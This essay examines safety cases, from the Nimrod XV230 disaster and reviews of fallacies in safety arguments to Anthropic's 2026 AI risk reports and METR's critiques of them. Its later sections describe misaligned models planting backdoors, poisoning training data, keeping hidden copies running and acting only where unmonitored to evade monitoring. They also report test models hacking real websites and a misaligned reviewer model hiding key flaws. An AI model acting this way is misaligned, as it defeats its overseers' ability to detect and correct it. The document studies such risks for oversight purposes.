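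Few complete safety cases are public, so page counts are hard to find. A published case for storing radioactive waste in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay has 22 pages. The only figure for the safety case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is almost 2,000 sides of A4, from an anonymous forum poster who signs as Ed and admits relying partly on hearsay. The guidance can also be long, with 48 pages in the manual and 39 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022).

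### Joining the parts

Large safety cases are often divided into modules, with one module guaranteeing what another assumes. Suppose a squadron receives pilots from a separate training school. The squadron's case assumes that anyone with the school's certificate can fly at night to an agreed standard. The school's case guarantees this, so the squadron doesn't have to repeat the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a symbol called an "away goal" for claims borrowed from another module.

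The manual recommends that the two organizations agree on the course content, the standard, and how the school will report any shortfall. It also suggests that the squadron test new arrivals to get some evidence of its own that the guarantee holds.

A guarantee in one module can stop matching the assumption in another even when neither module contains a mistake. If the squadron buys new night-vision equipment and the school keeps teaching the old kind, the school's certificate still accurately certifies training on the old equipment, but the squadron now needs crews trained on the new. Mathematicians had the same trouble when they cited theorems that had been stated with a hypothesis missing. The manual warns that such dependencies are often missed, particularly where designers rely on crews to follow a procedure or crews rely on a feature of the design.

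Modules can also depend on each other in a circle. A contractor that carries out test flights after maintenance may rely heavily on the air force's case, while the air force's case relies on the contractor's maintenance. This is fine if each relies on the other for a different claim. If both support the same claim only by citing each other, neither contains an argument for it.

Some activities may need their own module so that their particular precautions don't get lost in the main argument. One of the manual's examples is air-to-air refuelling, which probably caused the best-known failure of a safety case.

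### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which concludes in its executive summary that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

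The danger had built up in three stages. The original manufacturer fitted a hot duct in about 1969, British Aerospace added a connected system in about 1979, and in about 1989 it installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. The duct could reach 400 degrees, and the part of the fuselage where the fire started had no automatic fire suppression.

Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

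BAE's engineers listed the fatal hazard as H73. But they left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later classified H73 as "tolerable".

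Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to examine a document that confirms it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, who might have disagreed, had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to maintain its activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's later review. The ministry's logistics organization then had to cut its costs by 20 percent. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures explained some of the individual failures but did not excuse them.

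A later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), listed a dozen faults of military safety cases, beginning with "bureaucratic length". Consultants padded their reports to justify invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Some GSN diagrams were yards long. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written in-house with the help of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence did not adopt the new name.

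But length alone doesn't explain what happened. If the Nimrod case really had 2,000 pages, someone spending three minutes on each could have read it in two and a half working weeks. They might not have been able to judge every page, but counting the hazards marked "open" would have shown that the work was unfinished. The argument for rejecting the case may have been compact, since a short list of open hazards was enough.

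Similar criticisms came up earlier, in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the fatal 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. The inquiry heard that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen suggested keeping detailed risk assessments out of the main document and stating where to find them. This makes the main document easier to read, but someone still has to read the assessments.

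### Fallacies in published cases

The Nimrod reviewers hardly looked. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues measured what happens when reviewers do. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list:

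| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first case, the most common fault was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was supposed to support. One claim was that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises for this claim were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the design was valid.

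One version of the airspace case argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering how controllers hand aircraft over from one region to the next. Both reviewers caught this mistake.

The two reviewers agreed much less than their totals suggest. In the first case, they differed partly because reviewer A stopped marking a fallacy that kept recurring. In the airspace case, reviewer B found four of the ten fallacies that reviewer A found. If B found the same 40 percent of all the fallacies, there were about 20, and both reviewers missed about six of them in two pages. The true number is probably higher, because obvious fallacies are easier for both reviewers to spot.

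These counts don't show that any of the systems was dangerous, because Greenwell and colleagues judged only the reasoning, and two of the three cases were preliminary. Three cases are also far too few to give a rate for safety cases in general. But the two cases with diagrams had nearly all the fallacies, which suggests that drawing an argument as a diagram doesn't prevent bad reasoning.

The researchers then listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. One is the "verbose argument", in which irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim. They left out fallacies of deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain any. Three years later, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards.

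### Whether formal logic helps

The computer scientist Rushby distinguishes doubt about whether a safety case's premises are true from doubt about whether its conclusion follows from them. A machine can check only the second. In Rushby's proposal, reviewers read each piece of evidence and, if they accept it, add it to the case as an axiom. A program then checks whether the main claim follows from the axioms. Reviewers can also remove an assumption to see whether the proof fails without it.

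This would save expert attention for the parts that need it. Rushby thought logical mistakes might be a real danger in large cases, because proof software had found subtle flaws in his own work. But he called for experiments to test whether formal logic improves safety cases in practice.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalizing safety cases or similar arguments. Six of them claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None gave substantial evidence for this.

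Graydon also argued that a machine would miss the kinds of mistakes that Greenwell and colleagues found. Given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a computer will conclude that the Desert Bank is next to a river, even if the Desert Bank lends money. Each premise is true in one sense of the word "bank", so reviewers who looked at the premises one at a time might accept both without noticing that the argument uses the word in two senses.

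Another example in the survey includes a short formal proof that a computer system shows certain information only to human-resources staff. One premise, that only those staff have valid credentials, rests on an informal argument that administrators issue credentials in person and are honest. A program can check the proof, but only someone who knows the administrators can judge their honesty.

Formalizing a safety case can also move a doubt without reducing it. Most safety cases argue that the engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with all the ones they found. The engineers could still have missed a hazard. Replacing the first premise with "the engineers found every hazard" makes the argument logically valid, but all the uncertainty is now in the new premise.

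Still, Graydon may understate what an author can learn from writing the logic out. To formalize the airspace argument, an author would have to state the premise that if every region is safe, the whole airspace is safe. A machine would accept this, but a person who saw it on a line by itself might well think of the handovers between regions. Fukui found the gap in his magic-square proof in much the same way. The benefit depends on an author or reviewer wanting to find the gap.

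Formal logic also limits who can read the case. The Nimrod's maintenance crews knew more about its leaks than the consultants did, and few of them would have read a case written in symbols. AI systems have made translating a case into formal logic much easier since 2015, but the crews would still need a version in ordinary language, and someone would have to check that it matched the formal one.

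Engineers have had no more success quantifying doubts about premises. Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. According to Graydon, researchers have proposed many such methods, but none is known to be adequate in all circumstances.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, raises the more basic objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts this confirmation bias first among her criticisms. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about military safety cases, calling them "self-fulfilling prophesies". Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* drew particular attention in the United States after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010.

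The bias may spread to a regulator who reads an argument for safety and starts to think like its author. In a 2014 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list (*NYTimes*, 2014), Peter Ladkin asked why, if the problem was so serious, it didn't affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. It may affect them after all, since a congressional committee criticized conflicts of interest among these engineers after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. But the example also suggests that the bias isn't peculiar to safety cases, which supports Ladkin in one respect.

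Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes this. A simple comparison of industries can't settle the matter, because governments are more likely to demand safety cases where the work is already dangerous. Britain required them offshore after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

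Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some objections to them as based on false premises but consider the charge of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says earlier research found that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is a method called Assurance 2.0. It requires authors to search for and record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step or a piece of evidence. They must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The aim is a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision.

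Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Nimrod's flying record shows why this is useful. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2005 the fleet had flown with it for 16 years without a fatal fire. If a flawed fleet would have a fatal fire once every 30 years on average, it would still have a 59 percent chance of going 16 years without one. Someone who began with even odds that the design was sound should therefore have been only 63 percent sure after those 16 years.

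Searching for defeaters would not have been enough to save XV230, however. BAE's engineers had found one, H73, but left it open, and the project team then dismissed it on inadequate grounds. A rule against approving a case with unresolved defeaters would have stopped the handover in 2004, but only if the approvers had known how many were unresolved. The rule would not have stopped the project team from calling the hazard tolerable. Somebody with the knowledge and authority to disagree would have had to check that decision.

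### The cases nobody publishes

The flaws in the Nimrod safety case became public because 14 people died. Regulators seldom publish the cases they reject, and an operator who finds a serious flaw in time has little reason to publicize it. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 cases, send back 50 with dangerous flaws, and miss five, one of which leads to a crash. The public hears about the crash but not the 50 cases sent back, so it can't tell from the crash alone how many flaws the reviewers caught.

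The published record can therefore show how a review fails, but not how often reviews fail or how many accidents safety cases have prevented. The eight arguments that Greenwell and colleagues found are not a proper sample, because organizations had chosen to make them public. Mathematicians are better off because the articles behind the classification of finite simple groups were in print, so Axiom could check them.

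The alternatives to safety cases are also poorly understood. Aircraft software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether its standards work, or even what "working" would mean. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues propose that researchers first set out, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to help, and then look for ways to test it. One step is that reviewers notice bad cases, which researchers could test by planting flaws in real cases, as the medical journals did with papers. Regulators could also release rejected cases, with names and sensitive details removed, so that researchers could at least count the mistakes reviewers caught.

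## How safety arguments for AI systems are written and reviewed

Engineering companies seldom publish their safety cases, but the AI developer Anthropic now releases a long safety argument every three to six months, with some text redacted. Outside reviewers have read much of the redacted text, and in 2026 they twice publicly disagreed with how the company presented its case.

A system card, published with a new AI model, describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. In a risk report, a developer covers many of its models, including unreleased ones, and argues that the chance of a catastrophe is acceptably low. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written "sketches" and "templates", which show what a safety case might look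 like without arguing that any existing system is safe.

Risk reports are getting longer. Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage had 53 pages when it came out on February 11, 2026, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Anthropic's broader Risk Report for the same month has more than 100 pages. The August edition has 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is still about 80 times as long as the August edition.

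### The August 2026 risk report

The August report covers three dangers: misaligned models in positions of trust, AI systems that automate research, and help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes its most formal argument about the first, and Mowshowitz goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Roughly, a model is misaligned if its internal processing aims at something that a reasonable person who understood it fully would find clearly objectionable. Such a model might plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, or keep a hidden copy of itself running. Anthropic lists eight such pathways.

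The argument starts by dividing misalignment into three kinds. Either Anthropic already knows about it or it doesn't, and the unknown kind appears either across a wide range of inputs or only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the expected harm is the chance that it occurs, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic then rates these factors:

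| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, across many inputs | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, in particular circumstances | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The report has three other main claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could not plan or do much harm without leaving signs the company would notice. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low. Anthropic concludes that the claims support a rating of "very low", but chooses "low" to allow for its uncertainty.

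### Inference, evidence and judgement

The inference is short, and a reader who accepted all eight claims could easily accept the conclusion. But no program could check even this step as written, because the ratings are words. "Very low" times "somewhat low" has no definite value, and Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

Evidence fills most of the pages in a safety argument. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview covers the introduction, overview, threat model and method in four pages. The evidence starts on page 8 and continues to at least page 20.

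Most of the difficulty is in the judgements that connect the evidence to the claims. Part of the case for Claim 5 depends on a chain of four such judgements: a model that set out to do harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then prevent the harm. Suppose the monitoring catches one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of 30 is 96 percent. But a model that knew where it was unmonitored could make all 30 attempts there, and the chance would be close to zero.

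Claim 1 is supposed to rule this out. Other claims also depend on it, because Anthropic's failure to find severe hidden misalignment is reassuring only if such misalignment would have left something to find. The company acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is like the few claims in Viteri and DeDeo's proof networks that had hundreds of times the average influence, so a reviewer with little time should probably spend most of it on Claim 1.

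Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem. In one set of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Claim 7 depends even more on judgement, since its main support is that Anthropic tried hard to think of every pathway. Mowshowitz objects that eight dangers with prepared answers are a poor guide to dangers that nobody listed. One example of an unlisted danger is a series of failures at OpenAI that ended in a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the harm was a side effect of what the models were doing, whereas Anthropic's threat model covers harm that a model intends. Group theorists could find the missing quasithin case because they knew which parts their proof needed,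 but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

### A short argument with long evidence

At ten minutes a page, an expert could read the August report in 31 hours, so it is short enough for one person to check. A longer version of the reasoning would do little to make it more convincing, because the reader lacks access to the evidence and a way to settle the judgements.

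The evidence is too long for anyone to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one part of it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on some contractor traffic. Mowshowitz says this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Reading one exchange a minute, forty hours a week, would take one person more than a thousand years.

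Any safety argument from those eleven months that assumed the classifiers covered all traffic had a false premise. Someone had to check whether the classifiers were running to find the error, because rereading the argument would not have revealed it.

So one expert can follow the whole argument in the August report, unlike the classification of finite simple groups, which appears to be non-compact. Only the report's evidence is long. This may not last, because the argument depends on models being bad at hiding what they do. If they become good at it, Anthropic will need a different argument, which could be much longer.

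### A safety case based on debate

The 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate, by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, has an even simpler structure. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The case then rests on four claims:

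1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company uses the agent in a way that can tolerate some errors.

One person can easily check how these claims fit together, but the claims depend on open research problems, which the sketch identifies. The second claim needs a guarantee that honesty is the winning strategy, and researchers have proved this only under certain conditions, such as when the arguments are stable or short enough for an AI system to write out. It also needs training to produce debaters that play nearly as well as the theorems assume. Lean could check the theorems, but experiments would have to show whether training works that well. The argument is short but unfinished, and making it longer would not fill these gaps.

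### The engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers tend to start once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Testing an engine against bird strikes is only one of many steps.

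Critics say that AI researchers usually justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries, and that this justification doesn't apply if the researchers don't adopt those industries' methods. The criticism is fair, although the evidence that safety cases work in those industries is also thin.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning successful arguments into fixed rules, and to writing a separate case for one stage of development, such as the first phase of training. They think separate cases hide how the stages affect one another. But reviewers have to divide a very long argument somehow. Engineers divide safety arguments into modules, and AI developers could do the same.

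Some researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has argued that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development onwards. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI researchers' version of safety cases but not to the original.

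Anthropic's 2026 reports partly address the engineers' criticism. The April update has a section on how the company monitored training, and the August report describes several mistakes in training. Anthropic also reviewed its internal model, Model 2, before making it widely available to its staff. But that review was short, and most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model.

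### A true conclusion with a weak argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR (2026) read the unredacted February 2026 sabotage report and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

METR was much more critical of another part of Anthropic's case that February, the claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Much of the support came from a survey of 16 staff, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among the non-public evidence. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had said that the model could not replace researchers, up to 17 percent of the staff might still have disagreed (with 95 percent confidence). In its original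 review, METR (2026) criticized the small sample, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The conclusion was right but the published argument for it was inadequate, much as Axiom found with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. METR found the fault within about three months, whereas the error in the group theorists' proof lasted forty years.

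### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning if it comes from AI doing the research. In the public version of the August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

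METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

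The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated how close the company was to its own threshold and omitted the company's doubts about which side it was on. Only someone with access to Anthropic's private report could have noticed this. The prose of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper also differed from its Lean code, but anyone could compare the two.

METR published this review alongside a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the study at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

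METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
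| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest arithmetic, AI then accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one, below the threshold. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, well above it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. People who have seen the same measurements can therefore disagree about whether it has been crossed.

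### Who can see the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

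Anthropic's reason for withholding pages is serious. If they explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the danger worse. Withholding them also suits the company commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced a given redaction. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, which gives readers some protection against excessive secrecy.

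Referees of a mathematical paper usually see the same proof as later readers. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not finish checking it, but others could continue where they stopped. Most people who doubt METR's conclusion can't continue the checking themselves.

Anthropic now gives outside reviewers better terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, who get company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR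 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that the company can no longer veto the team's findings.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In October it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

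### Whether anyone can repeat the check

A sceptic with a large enough computer can download the Riemann proof and run an independent checker on it, but repeating METR's assessment would require Anthropic's permission. The public data can lead to a different answer. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, but that argument doesn't hold once Anthropic's internal models are included.

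Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second group with the same access could at least repeat METR's calculations and see whether it reached the same judgement. But the two groups would not be fully independent, since anything missing from the company's records would mislead both. Mowshowitz also endorses a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

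### How long a verdict lasts

A safety argument for an AI system can go out of date while it is being reviewed, unlike a mathematical proof. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15, and METR's reviews of the report came out on October 20 and November 5. If METR's main estimate is right, the sixteen weeks from July 15 to November 5 brought about as much progress as seven months at the earlier pace. Anthropic had also released two more Opus models by then.

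A developer can make a verdict last longer by basing its argument on how it builds models rather than on one model. According to METR's (2026) summary, the first general claim in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report covers any model that Anthropic trains in the near future under its current standard practices. Such a claim remains useful when a new model comes out, but someone has to check that the practices haven't changed and that the new model's greater ability doesn't undermine the reasoning. Anthropic published its separate assessment of Claude Mythos Preview only eight weeks after the Opus report.

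Even a single release can change faster than reviewers can test it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word for it. Anyone who changes a proof in Lean can recheck it by running the kernel again, but a developer that changes its safeguards may need weeks of new testing, and the original testers may not be available.

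### Who gains from acceptance

Anthropic writes the risk reports, decides how to word the public version, and benefits if readers accept its conclusions. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and depends on the company for access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

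In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR fails a stricter test. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

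METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In the Nimrod case, the independent adviser approved work that its representatives had not read. METR read closely enough to find one miscounted survey answer, and it has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and one of its statements less informative than it could have been. But an honest reviewer can still depend on the company's goodwill, and the record doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a profitable model.

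Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is authorized to request an external review of a risk report without waiting for management. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August edition and thinks it should next time.

### AI systems as reviewers

The August report includes a review by Claude, the model family it assesses. Claude questioned Anthropic's argument that its models had probably not just learned to do well on the company's alignment tests. It cited a failure that Anthropic describes much later in the report. Because of badly configured filters, the company had repeatedly trained its models on transcripts in which an AI system pretends to be aligned. Reviewers often miss connections between distant sections when each person reviews only part of a long argument.

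Mowshowitz had a similar experience with Claude Opus. A METR staff member had looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz took this as good news until Claude, which was helping to edit the post, pointed out that it wasn't, because the worst weaknesses were already on Anthropic's list.

These are only two examples, and nobody knows how many flaws Claude missed. Its review is also least useful against the danger the report is most concerned with. A misaligned Claude that was good at hiding it could write a thoughtful review that criticized minor points and did not mention the important one. A model from another company would be a better second reader, though it might miss some of the same flaws. The same concern applies to METR's outside assessment, because METR used most of its free allowance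 of Anthropic's models to analyse data.
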